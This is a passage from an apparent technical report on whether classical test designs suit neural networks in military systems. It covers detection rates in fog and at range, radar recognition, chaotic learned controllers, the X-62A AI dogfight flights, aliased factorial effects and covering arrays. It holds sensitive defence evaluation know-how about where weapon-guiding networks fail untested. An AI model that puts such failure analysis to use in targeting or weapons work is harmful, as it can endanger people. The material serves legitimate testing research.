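p(r) = 1 − Φ((r − 3)/0.5),

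where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. This gives a smooth curve:

| Range (km) | Trucks detected (%) |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | 98 |
| 2.5 | 84 |
| 3.0 | 50 |
| 3.5 | 16 |
| 4.0 | 2 |

With 1,000 scenes, each jump moves the average by only a tenth of a percentage point. The result is a probit curve, which is familiar to equipment testers. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, list probit and the similar logistic curve as the most common models for pass-or-fail reliability data that depend on other variables.

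Classical interpolation works well here. The absolute value of this curve's second derivative never exceeds 0.97 per square kilometre, so a straight line between test points half a kilometre apart is off by at most 3 percentage points (from the bound M h²/8). At 2.75 km, the line predicts 67 per cent and the true rate is 69 per cent.

The curve is smooth because the scenes vary. If the thresholds had a standard deviation of 50 metres instead of 500, detection would fall from 84 to 16 per cent within 100 metres, and M would be a hundred times larger. The shape of the curve therefore depends on the test range as well as the network. A trial that uses one model of truck on one stretch of desert may well produce such a steep curve, even if the network's average performance over a whole campaign would fall gradually.

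Real networks can lose and regain a target several times, but those changes also tend to cancel out in the average when they occur at different points in different scenes. For example, Wani and colleagues ran 27,944 trials of small image shifts. In 694 of them a correct answer became wrong, and in 618 a wrong answer became correct. Accuracy fell by less than 0.3 percentage points, so someone who looked only at the average would conclude that the shifts had almost no effect. Rotations lowered accuracy more. In 6,986 trials, 390 answers became wrong and 262 became right, a net loss of nearly two percentage points.

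### Fog, blur and noise

In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) tested five networks on 1,000 photographs degraded in ten ways, such as blur, noise and darkening, at ten levels each. Average accuracy mostly fell gradually as the degradation increased, and Lohn argued that critics had overstated how brittle these networks were.

However, the curves had different shapes. Under one kind of blur, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line and then levelled off. Many small obstructions, such as falling snow, reduced accuracy more than one large obstruction that hid the same share of the image. Under darkening and brightening, the decline differed in both shape and size across the five networks, so a tester cannot assume that one network's curve fits another.

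Fog gives a less comfortable result, and it is a condition in which soldiers will certainly use these systems. In the standard physical model, the brightness that reaches the camera from an object at distance d is

I = J e^(−βd) + A(1 − e^(−βd)),

where J is the object's brightness without fog, A is the brightness of the fog itself and β measures how thick the fog is. Contrast shrinks by the factor e^(−βd), so the image changes perfectly smoothly as the fog thickens.

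Detection changes more abruptly. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) tested YOLOv5m, a detector with about 21 million parameters, on video of small drones with artificial fog added at ten levels, from β = 0.05 to 0.14. The scenes were identical at every level except for the fog. In one frame shown in the paper, the detector finds the drone at 0.05 and, with less confidence, at 0.06, but misses it at every level from 0.07 on. That is a single scene with a single threshold, as in the range example.

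Levy Birkental and colleagues scored the detector by mean average precision, which combines missed targets, false alarms and how accurately the detector draws a box around each target. This score also fell steeply, by 96 per cent from clear air to the thickest fog, with most of the drop between β = 0.05 and 0.10. A tester who measured only clear air and the thickest fog and assumed a straight line between them would overestimate performance in moderate fog. Testers can put more test points where the curve is steep, as they do near Mach 1, but for a network they must first find the steep part.

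The exact values warrant some caution. The artificial fog was thickest at the centre of the picture, where most of the drones were because the camera operators had been following them, so the β values do not convert into metres of visibility. The study also tested no fog levels between clear air and β = 0.05, and its test set contained 91 video sequences, so it had far fewer independent scenes than frames.

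How smoothly performance changes depends partly on the training data. When Levy Birkental and colleagues trained the same detector on a mixture of clear and foggy images, its score rose by up to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its performance in clear air fell by 9.1 per cent. It kept working in thicker fog than before, but its performance still collapsed in the thickest. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) reports a similar pattern for three sizes of a newer detector, YOLO11. The versions trained only on clear images had the lowest average scores in fog, and their scores varied most between fog levels. If a developer retrains the network after a trial, the steep drop in performance may move to conditions that the testers did not measure.

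The scale on the horizontal axis can also mislead. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) compared the numbered severity levels that image benchmarks use and found that the steps are unevenly spaced. "Gaussian blur" at level 3 can mean different amounts of blur in different benchmarks. A curve plotted against such levels may look gentle or abrupt only because of how the steps were chosen. The levels also don't rank difficulty across different kinds of degradation. In *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a mild distortion like the view through frosted glass lowered the scores of nine vision-language models by 8.1 percentage points on average, while severe darkening lowered them by only 1.6. Military testers can avoid much of this confusion by measuring fog in metres of visibility and light in lux.

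Performance does not have to fall steadily as conditions worsen. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models on 19 kinds of degradation and found that mild degradation could raise accuracy, because unstable wrong answers happened to become right. Two-level designs assume only that the response keeps rising or keeps falling, and even this weak assumption can fail here. This is probably a minor problem for trials that compare clear air with dense fog, where the overall decline is much larger than these small gains.

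### Infrared and radar

Infrared cameras also have a well-known failure region. They depend on temperature differences, and a parked vehicle heats and cools at a different rate from the ground around it. The two usually reach the same temperature once in the morning and once in the evening, and the vehicle nearly disappears from the image. Engineers call this thermal crossover. Tests at noon and midnight would miss it, but testers understand the physics, so they know roughly when to look.

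Public infrared benchmarks offer little evidence about whether performance changes smoothly. Levy Birkental and colleagues report that the best tracker scores 68 per cent on one thermal benchmark of small drones and 36 per cent on a newer one with more tiny targets and busier backgrounds. Neither benchmark includes bad weather. The drop shows that scores depend heavily on the choice of scenes, but the benchmarks differ in several ways at once, so it does not show whether performance declines gradually between them.

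A radar's raw signal can change sharply with viewing angle even before a network processes it. When a radar views a tank from the side, echoes from the front and back alternately reinforce and cancel each other as the tank turns. For a tank of length L = 7 m and a wavelength λ = 3 cm, a full cycle takes a turn of λ/2L, or about an eighth of a degree. Since the 1950s, radar engineers have treated this fluctuation as random and predicted the average detection rate rather than individual echoes. This is a good precedent for treating a network's response the same way, provided that its failures are similarly scattered.

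The best-known public data on recognising ground vehicles by radar come from MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a US military research programme of the 1990s. Its aircraft imaged tanks, other armoured vehicles and trucks with synthetic aperture radar, which builds a detailed image from many echoes along the flight path. In the standard experiment, researchers train a recogniser on images taken at a downward angle of 17° and test it on images taken at 15°. Tests under "extended operating conditions" use images that differ more from the training data, such as those taken at 30° or 45°, or those showing different versions of the same vehicle.

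Convolutional networks classify nearly all images correctly in the standard experiment and do almost as well at 30°, but recognition methods have generally done much worse at 45°. The standard experiments have no test angles between 17° and 30° or between 30° and 45°. They show roughly how far test conditions can differ from the training data before accuracy drops sharply, but provide very little evidence of how it changes between the tested angles, even though the small change over the first 13 degrees seems to support interpolation. The high scores may also overstate how well the networks recognise vehicles, because the networks can learn to recognise the patch of ground around each one.

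### When all the scenes fail together

Averaging removes failures that strike different scenes at different points. It cannot remove a failure that strikes them all at the same point.

In the example of trucks at 2 to 4 km, the camera might change its zoom as it approaches a target, blurring the picture between 2.8 and 2.7 km. If the network detects only 5 per cent of trucks in that interval, tests at 2.5 and 3 km would still give 84 and 50 per cent. A probit curve would fit both results exactly and predict 69 per cent at 2.75 km. As with the blind sun angle, testing more scenes at the same ranges would not correct that prediction.

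Suppose instead that each scene has its own 100-metre blind band, placed at random between 2 and 4 km. Each scene is affected as badly as before, but at any given range only one scene in twenty is in its band. The average curve therefore drops by about a twentieth throughout that interval and remains smooth. The tests at 2.5 and 3 km would reflect the same loss, so the prediction at 2.75 km would be too high by very little, if at all.

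The effect of the shared band depends on the job. The band lowers the average detection rate between 2 and 4 km from 50 to about 47 per cent. A drone approaching the truck at 20 metres a second crosses the band in five seconds, and then has a good chance of detecting it at 2.6 km. A fixed camera watching a road 2.75 km away would miss almost everything that drove past.

There is evidence for both patterns. The errors that Madan and colleagues found were scattered across camera positions, which is harmless for averages. Alcorn and colleagues found much more overlap. In one set of rotations, the network failed on all fifteen four-wheeled vehicles in 83 per cent of the poses. YOLOv3, a detector trained on different photographs, also failed on 75.5 per cent of the poses that Inception-v3 confidently misclassified. These failures covered broad regions of unusual poses rather than narrow bands,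 but they show that failures can coincide across scenes.

Nobody has good public figures on how common narrow shared failures are. Benchmarks that raise fog or blur in five or ten steps miss any failure that occurs only between two steps, so their smooth curves are not proof that such failures are rare. The single-image experiments don't show that they are common either, because most of those errors may well cancel out.

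Testers are more likely to find the blurred band, without adding scenes, if they vary the range more. If they spread 200 scenes evenly between 2 and 4 km instead of putting 100 at each of two ranges, about ten will fall in the band. The curve predicts seven detections in those ten scenes, but the network will probably make one or none. This works when the band depends on a single factor and covers a twentieth of the values tested. Finding the band is much harder when it is narrower or appears only at a particular combination of range, light and background.

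### Which test objectives survive

Even if performance does not change smoothly, testers can still check a requirement that the network detect at least 80 per cent of trucks at 2.5 km. They measure the detection rate at that range, over scenes that represent the expected mission, and need no assumption about performance at other ranges. They can compare two networks on the same scenes for the same reason. They can also find out which conditions matter most, as long as they look for broad trends and vary each condition over a range where its trend is large.

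Interpolating the average rate at an untested condition is reasonable when the curve between neighbouring test points is gentle, extra tests in the gaps agree with it, and nobody has retrained the network since. In fog, the test points may have to be close together. The evidence does not support extrapolating beyond the tested range, and the MSTAR results at 45° are a reason to avoid it.

Classical test designs cannot verify a requirement that detection never fall below 40 per cent at any range up to 3 km. In the example with the blurred band, a network can pass at every tested range and still fall far below 40 per cent at 2.75 km. Testers also cannot use these designs to predict whether the network will find a particular truck, or to guarantee that a failure seen on one flight will recur on the next, so an investigator who wants to reproduce the failure needs the recorded sensor data.

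All of this affects how testers should spend their flights. A thousand frames of the same truck are not a thousand independent trials. If the correlation between the results of any two frames is 0.5, they carry about as much information on the average detection rate as

1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.5) ≈ 2

independent scenes. Two short passes over different trucks in different places would be worth as much as the whole recording.

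## Does a neural network that controls a vehicle or weapon respond smoothly?

A control network's output affects its next input, whereas a detector that misses a truck in one photograph doesn't change the next photograph. If the network steers a drone slightly left, the next measurements come from a slightly different place. Over hundreds of commands, small differences can shrink or grow, and which of these happens largely determines whether testers can predict one flight from another.

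Suppose two flights start a distance d apart and every step multiplies the gap by a factor g. After n steps the gap is

d × gⁿ.

If g is 0.9, a gap of 10 metres shrinks to about 5 centimetres in 50 steps. If g is 1.1, a gap of 1 centimetre grows to about 1.2 metres in the same number of steps. During a real flight, g varies. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the long-run average of the logarithm of g. Nearby paths converge when λ is negative and separate exponentially when it is positive.

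A steady g of 1.1 gives a λ of about 0.095 per step. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes 1/λ, the Lyapunov time, as the horizon beyond which predictions of a system's state are effectively meaningless. That horizon would be ten or eleven steps here, which is too pessimistic for a tester who can set the starting point accurately, because the gap grows only 2.7-fold in that time. But setting the starting point ten times more precisely extends the prediction by only about 24 steps.

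### When growth defeats interpolation

Growth alone does not harm a designed experiment. If a drone's final position were always 117 times its starting offset, the response would be a straight line, and two tests would determine it. But most responses have limits. A heading, for example, returns to its starting point after 360°. If differences in heading grow 117-fold, every extra 3.07° in the initial heading turns the final heading through a full circle. Trials spaced 3.07° apart would all end on the same heading, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the initial heading made no difference.

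A system is chaotic when nearby paths separate exponentially but stay within bounds. Such a system can still be smooth in the strict sense. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) points out that the total score on a task is provably smooth if the task has a fixed length and the underlying motion is differentiable. Since every mission ends, the error bound M h²/8 may still apply, but M can be far too large for the bound to be useful. If g is 1.1, a sufficiently small change in the starting state can grow 190 million times larger after 200 steps.

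### Jumps at decision boundaries

Many control networks choose from a list of actions, such as turning left or turning right. The network gives each action a score, and the system takes the highest. When two scores are nearly tied, a tiny change in the input can switch the action, much as it can flip a detector's result near its threshold. The choice can also be between whole styles of flying. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes software for simulated dogfights that switched between several control policies, each trained for a different part of the fight. DARPA is the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the trials were its 2020 contest between AI pilots.

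A drone flying towards a tree might only be able to choose left or right. It passes the tree on whichever side it starts, even if it starts only a millimetre off centre. If the left side leads to open ground and the right side to a dead end, the mission result changes abruptly at the centre line. Testers can fit a separate surface on each side of such a boundary, as they do around Mach 1, but they have to find it first. For a network with dozens of inputs, that boundary may depend on all of them at once.

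A network that outputs a continuous steering angle avoids the jump, but the drone's sideways position when it reaches the tree then changes continuously with its starting offset. Some offsets take the drone past the tree on the left and others on the right, so at least one in between takes it straight into the trunk. Suppose the offset grows 117-fold on the way, and the drone crashes if it arrives within half a metre of the trunk's centre. The starting offsets that cause a crash then form a band 8.5 millimetres wide. If flights start anywhere within a two-metre strip, about one in 235 hits the tree. Faster growth would make the band narrower, so crashes would be rarer but harder for testers to find.

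### Experiments on learned controllers

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, examined how often trained networks behave like this by measuring Lyapunov exponents on seven simulated tasks, ranging from moving a point to a target and balancing a pole on a cart to making jointed figures walk and run. For each task, they trained three networks with each of three reinforcement-learning algorithms (SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3). They then shifted the starting state by 0.0001 and measured how fast the original and shifted paths separated over 1,000 steps.

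On the point and pole tasks, SAC and TD3 had negative exponents, meaning the networks corrected the shift, while Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic. On the four standing, walking and running tasks, all three algorithms produced chaotic motion. A controller that took no action had an exponent of zero on every task, so the instability came from the networks' control.

These controllers were sensitive to small differences even when they performed well. Dreamer V3 scored 949 out of 1,000 on the walking task, yet its average exponent was 0.16, enough to turn a difference of 0.0001 into a difference of 1 in fewer than 60 steps. In another run, changing a walker's initial torso angle by 0.0005° put it on a clearly different course after 50 steps.

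A controller can score highly and still move chaotically because the score depends on only some of the body's motion. Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, explain that the standard walking score for a simulated humanoid depends on the height, angle and speed of its torso, so training leaves the rest of its motion unconstrained. A tester who measured only average speed might therefore see a smooth response even if nobody could predict which foot would be forward. However, in their 2024 experiments, Young and Pugeault found that the scores themselves were chaotic on all four of the harder tasks. When they varied the size of a single small push to one walker, some pushes cut the total score heavily even though the average stayed high.

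Developers can reduce the problem. In the 2026 work, Young and Pugeault ran each trained network from 128 starting positions, picked the run with the best score and trained the network further to stay close to that run. For SAC on the humanoid walking task, this cut the exponent from 0.192 to 0.003 and slightly raised the score. The results for PPO, another algorithm, were uneven, and its exponent on one walking task rose from 0.046 to 0.053. A low exponent is useful only if the controller also performs its task. Before any extra training, PPO had low exponents on the humanoid tasks, probably because a robot that has fallen over is very stable, but it scored less than 100 out of 1,000 on them.

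Their scores can also hide failures, because they are interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the runs. A controller that fell over from one starting position in ten could still have a nearly perfect score, so a military tester would want to see the results from the worst quarter.

### How much closer would the tests have to be?

Wang and colleagues offer a way to turn these exponents into a statement about test spacing. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later results, so that a result n steps ahead counts for γⁿ of its face value, and γ is most often 0.99. Wang and colleagues prove that if λ is less than −ln γ, which is about 0.01 in this case, a small change in the starting state changes the total score at most in proportion. If λ is larger, the most they can guarantee is that two starting states a distance h apart differ in score by no more than

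C h^α, where α = −ln γ / λ

and C is a constant. Before the extra training, the SAC networks had average exponents between 0.04 and 0.21, all above the threshold. Afterwards, five of the six were below it. For the humanoid walker before extra training, α is about 0.05. Halving the spacing between tests would cut the guaranteed error by less than 4 per cent, whereas it cuts M h²/8 to a quarter. Halving the guaranteed error would mean placing the tests about 550,000 times closer together.

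This is a worst-case guarantee for a task that never ends, so a real system's response may be much smoother. But it shows why test budgets that work for smooth systems can fail completely for chaotic ones.

The same paper has a similar result for changes in a network's weights, with experiments on three simulated machines. The total score changed smoothly with the weights for a simple pendulum, but not for the acrobot, a two-link pendulum with a motor at the middle joint. For a one-legged hopping robot, the score was nearly a straight line when γ was 0.8, so that only the first few steps counted much, and became jagged when γ was 0.99. So a controller that is predictable over a short task can be unpredictable over a long one. Wang and colleagues used random weights rather than trained controllers, so this is weaker evidence about finished systems than the measured exponents.

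### Networks that copy a pilot

Some control networks learn by imitating an expert, which may be a human or another controller. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that small copying errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the vehicle recovers from disturbances both on its own and under the expert's control. Once the network drifts off the expert's path, it encounters situations that the demonstrations did not cover, and its actions there can increase the drift. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations avoid the problem.

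Another remedy is to have the network react less often. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies networks that choose several actions at a time and carry them out without checking the vehicle's state in between. This helps when the feedback itself amplifies errors. Testers therefore can't rely on trials with a human pilot to show how the same vehicle will respond under a network.

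### Evidence that feedback absorbs errors

Feedback is also the main way engineers make machines predictable. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) compared simulated robots that followed motor commands fixed in advance with robots whose networks reacted to their current state. With fixed commands, the score changed less smoothly with the commands as the movements grew longer, from 1 to 20 seconds. With the reacting networks, the score changed much more smoothly when the weights were varied slightly from their trained values. This is only indirect evidence for testers, who vary the starting conditions rather than the weights.

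Learned controllers also work on real machines. They have beaten champion human pilots at drone racing, where an error of a few centimetres, if it kept growing, would soon crash the drone into a gate. They have also flown fighter aircraft, though with conventional software underneath. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) covers tests on the X-62A, a modified F-16, of a filter that keeps the aircraft within safety limits. It describes pitch-rate and roll-rate commands that other software converts into movements of the control surfaces. A network can therefore decide how to turn while conventional flight control steadies the airframe, which is unstable without its flight computer. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning* shows that, for unstable systems, no amount of passively copying an expert can rule out errors that grow exponentially.

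Aircraft may also be easier to control than walking robots because they have no feet striking the ground. But in a dogfight, the opponent reacts to every small difference.

### The X-62A flights

The most detailed public example of learned control in a military aircraft is the X-62A, used in Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme DARPA began in 2019. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the teams tested their AI pilots, or agents, in software alone and then with aircraft hardware connected to the simulation before flying them.

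Live flights began in December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counts twelve that month, some for its own programme. The ACE teams varied the starting conditions and the simulated opponents and weapons. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), their programme manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results".

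By September 2023 the ACE team had flown 21 times, ending with mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots were on board and never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. Officials withheld the win-loss figures, and these accounts give no results for individual starting conditions, so they provide little evidence about whether the AI responds smoothly.

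The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code over the 21 flights. The team could load new software while the aircraft waited to take off, and pilots switched between versions of an agent in the air, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). These changes help development but complicate a designed experiment, which pools its runs on the assumption that they all test the same system. Testers could make software version a factor, but then each version would have only a few runs.

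In its February 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense lists rapid configuration changes among the reasons testers struggle to generalise from particular tests. It leaves a fuller discussion of reinforcement learning to later editions, so the guidebook contains little guidance on the closed-loop problem.

### Did the aircraft behave like the simulation?

Agreement with simulation matters because simulators can run far more missions than any test range. If a simulator is wrong by a small amount e at every step, the total error after n steps is

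e (gⁿ − 1)/(g − 1).

This comes to 1,164 times e after 50 steps if g is 1.1, but never exceeds 10 times e if g is 0.9. A large mismatch in flight may therefore mean either that the simulator is poor, or that the simulator is good and the controller amplifies small errors.

Accounts of the X-62A differ in tone. In The War Zone's *Next big challenge for AI dogfighting is keeping track of enemies*, James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, spoke of "many deviations" from simulation. These arose even though the agents received the opponent's position over a data link instead of having to find it with sensors. Valpiani's team wanted to isolate variables and then slowly widen what it tested. This is sensible for safety, but changing one factor at a time can miss an interaction like the one in the missile trial.

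*Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, a participating company, reports that in early flights the company's agent closed on the opponent too aggressively for gun attacks to be practical. Pilots suggested a rule that linked closing speed to range, and engineers built it into the training.

Later work sounds more encouraging. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) claims "robust sim-to-real transfer" for agents that evaded simulated missiles at more than 100 test points. Aerospace America reports that at least five agents reached the live phase, which consisted of about six flights in autumn 2025. The agents' developers had randomly varied the simulated physics during training, hoping that the real aircraft would fall within the range the agents had practised on. If the agents' performance in flight matched the simulation as closely as the company suggests,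 the controllers probably did not amplify errors much during those manoeuvres. But the company is describing its own product and gives no figures. It probably has the data to show how close the match was, because the project also tested algorithms that monitor how closely an agent reproduces its simulated performance in flight.

In the most recent tests, which ended in April 2026, the X-62A tracked a live T-38 jet using a real infrared sensor in its control loop, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights. Even if these were 27 independent attempts and all of them succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as 10 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The sensor also adds another source of error,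 because briefly losing track of the target can change the aircraft's next turn, and with it the sensor's angle to the target.

In July 2026, AI was also flying a modified standard F-16. Valpiani, by then a programme manager at DARPA, said "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI (DARPA, 2026).

### When testers can interpolate between missions

Interpolation is most likely to work when the network keeps bringing the vehicle back to something fixed, such as a waypoint or a place in a formation. Feedback then shrinks initial differences between runs, as it did for SAC and TD3 on the point and pole tasks. Interpolation is much less likely to work in long engagements that can unfold in many ways, such as dogfights.

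The product of λ and the number of steps gives a rough guide to how much a small difference will grow. A network that issues ten commands a second issues 600 in a minute. With the humanoid walker's exponent after extra training, 0.0034, a small difference grows about eightfold in a minute, which many tests can tolerate. With its exponent before that training, 0.19, a difference of 0.0001 reaches 1 in about five seconds. A walking robot's exponent shouldn't be applied to an aircraft, but testers can estimate the aircraft's own exponent by simulating pairs of missions with almost identical starts.

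As with detection rates, the average can be smooth even when single flights are chaotic. In the heading example, if gusts and launch errors varied the initial heading at random with a standard deviation of 2°, the swings in the average northward speed would shrink to less than a thousandth of their original size. Testers could interpolate that average safely, but measuring it would take many runs. Estimating a win rate near 50 per cent to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 independent engagements at each test condition, which is practical in a simulator but hardly in live flight.

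Sparrow and colleagues objected to judging systems by outcomes alone. Their objection is stronger for control networks, because testers can see two paths separate in recordings of a single pair of flights long before they have flown enough missions to see any difference in the win rate.

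## Do a few conditions and simple combinations of them explain a network's failures?

Besides smoothness, classical test designs assume that few effects are large (effect sparsity) and that higher-order interactions are small (effect hierarchy). In the experiments so far, the effects of single conditions and pairs of conditions predict a network's average performance under combined conditions fairly well, but they are much worse at predicting which individual inputs will fail.

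### A simple failure that looks complicated

Suppose the network guiding the missile in the five-factor, sixteen-run trial described earlier fails whenever range is long, airspeed is high and jamming is on, and never otherwise. Two of the sixteen runs meet all three conditions, so those two fail.

Let A, B and C be the codes for range, airspeed and jamming, each +1 at the high level and −1 at the low level. The expression below equals 1 when the weapon fails and 0 when it works:

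(1 + A)(1 + B)(1 + C)/8 = (1 + A + B + C + AB + AC + BC + ABC)/8

An effect is twice its coefficient, so this failure produces three main effects, three two-factor interactions and one three-factor interaction, each of 25 percentage points. Hierarchy does not hold, because the three-factor interaction is as large as any main effect.

In this design, that three-factor interaction (ABC) is an alias of the interaction between the other two factors, variant and altitude (DE). An analyst who assumes that three-factor interactions are small will report that the new missile fails more often than the old one at high altitude and less often at low altitude, although neither factor affects the failure rate. If the analyst keeps all seven estimates in the model, its predictions are wrong by 25 percentage points at all sixteen untested combinations. At six of them it predicts a failure rate of minus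 25 per cent, which is impossible and should make the analyst suspect the model.

The two failing runs are the only ones with long range, high airspeed and jamming together, so listing them helps the tester find a possible rule, that the weapon fails when all three are present. But the sixteen results fit another rule equally well, that the weapon fails at long range and high airspeed if the new missile flies high or the old one flies low. The tester could decide between these rules with one more shot, firing the new missile at low altitude with long range, high airspeed and jamming. The weapon would fail under the first rule and work under the second.

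The same arithmetic applies to any failure that needs several conditions at once:

| Conditions that must coincide | True effects, all equal in size | Size of each (percentage points) | Failing runs out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 50 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 25 | 2 |
| 4 | 15 | 12.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 31 | 6.25 | 0 or 1 |

The real missile trial resembles the second row, with two main effects and an interaction of nearly equal size.

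The last row is the hardest case. If the system fails in only one of the 32 combinations, the sixteen-run design has an even chance of leaving that combination out. If the design includes it, all 15 estimated effects are 12.5 points in size. None stands out, so the standard analysis gives no reason to call any effect real. The tester can still see that one run failed, but might attribute the failure to chance. The results would also be identical if the failure needed only four of the five conditions.

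Random misses make this harder. If the weapon also misses one shot in ten for unrelated reasons, and each run is a single shot, every estimated effect has a standard error of about 15 points, which makes effects of 12.5 or even 25 points difficult to detect. Effects would be much easier to detect in a perception network tested on 100 independent images per run, where the standard error would be about 1.5 points.

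A failure can therefore have a short description and still violate effect sparsity. Software testers rely on a different kind of simplicity, where only a few conditions have to occur together to cause a failure.

### Few conditions trigger ordinary software faults

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted how many conditions had to coincide to trigger each known fault in a program. They analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Testing every pair of settings could have detected 97 per cent of the flaws in 109 medical device recalls that had enough detail to judge, and the most complicated flaw took four conditions to trigger. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 per cent of failures, and none needed more than six.

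The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this the interaction rule. Its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends testing all combinations of four to six factors when a program needs very strong assurance.

Some famous failures had even simpler causes. On the USS Yorktown, a zero in one database field caused a division by zero that crashed the ship's network and disabled the ship. Results were more mixed for the Remote Agent, which ran NASA's Deep Space 1 probe without human intervention. Testing pairs of values in its planning software found more than 80 per cent of some classes of bug, but only about half of the bugs in the software's engine and interfaces.

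One likely reason software failures usually involve only a few conditions is that people write programs as a series of decisions, each of which usually checks only a few variables. For example, a programmer might write an instruction that applies when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2. If that instruction is wrong, meeting those two conditions is enough to expose the error. A trained network has no such list of decisions, and each of its units can combine hundreds of inputs, so this reason does not apply to networks.

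Kuhn and colleagues did not claim that the rule was universal. They proposed collecting failure histories for each class of system and using them to set the depth of testing. They also warned that the method might work less well for real-time software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events. Most control networks fit this description.

### Covering arrays

If no failure needs more than two conditions, a tester only has to try every pair of levels, and one test can include many pairs. Ten factors with five levels each have 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. They form 45 pairs of factors, each with 25 pairs of levels, so the tester has 1,125 pairs to try. A single test includes 45 of them, so at least 25 tests are necessary. Ten factors need somewhat more than 25 because some pairs inevitably appear twice.

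A covering array is a set of tests that achieves this. Its strength is the number of factors whose combinations it covers, so an array that covers every pair has strength two. The sixteen-run missile design is also a covering array of strength four, because it contains every combination of any four of its five factors. It was therefore certain to include the combination of range, airspeed and jamming that caused the failure, even though the analysis then attributed the failure to variant and altitude.

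Covering arrays do not solve that second problem. Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, note that an array can detect a failure without identifying its cause. An array also guarantees coverage only up to its strength. Any three of the ten factors have 125 combinations of levels, and 40 tests can include at most 40 of them.

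Even within its strength, an array is certain to expose a failure only if the failure happens every time its conditions occur. Suppose a network misses 30 per cent of trucks in fog at dusk. A test with one truck in those conditions has a 70 per cent chance of showing no failure. The tester would need nine different trucks to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one miss, and more to show that the miss rate is unusually high. Testing that many trucks costs much more in flight than with stored images.

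Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) note in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* that testers also have to replace each continuous factor with a few values. An array can miss a narrow failure region between those values, however many factors it combines.

### Sparse interactions among words

The best-known evidence that networks have sparse interactions comes from language models. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding which parts of an input drive a model's output. The method hides some of the words, records how the output changes, and repeats this with other words hidden. This is a two-level factorial experiment in which every word is a factor with the levels "shown" and "hidden". The Fourier coefficients it estimates are the usual main effects and interactions on a different scale.

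Methods that score each word separately give misleading results for "never" and "fails" in the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". SPEX finds that the two words matter as a pair.

An input of 100 words has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns of hidden words. SPEX needs about 20,000 of them to find interactions of up to five words. It deliberately uses aliasing, with sets of patterns that each add many coefficients together. If only a few coefficients are large, many of the sums contain just one large coefficient, which the algorithm identifies from how its sign changes when the patterns shift. If many coefficients were large, most sums would mix several of them and the algorithm could fail. Testers using classical designs make a similar assumption when they attribute an estimate to one effect and ignore its aliases.

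In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) checked whether the parts of a large interaction also tend to have large effects. If three words interact strongly, for instance, the pairs among them should also matter. They took 20 inputs each from two tasks, judging film reviews and matching captions to images, and fitted models that explained more than 90 per cent of the variation in the network's output. On average, more than 80 per cent of the combinations formed by removing one part from a large interaction were also among the largest effects. Statisticians call this pattern heredity, and Li and colleagues found something similar in their collection of industrial experiments.

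The effects were also sparse. About 200 coefficients matched the accuracy of the full fitted model, although a 512-word review has 130,816 possible word pairs alone. Models without interactions stopped improving as the researchers added more data, so main effects were not enough. Kang and colleagues also cite proofs by Ren and others that networks have such sparse interactions, under assumptions about how a network's output behaves as inputs are hidden.

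These results are good evidence of simple structure, but they describe the average over random patterns of hidden words. A model can explain 90 per cent of the variation across those patterns and still be badly wrong for a few of them. Sparse interactions can also be hard to understand. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that researchers struggle to interpret the logical combinations of words that SPEX finds.

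### Why words and image patches are not operating conditions

A network with few interactions among image patches may still have many interactions among range, weather and light.

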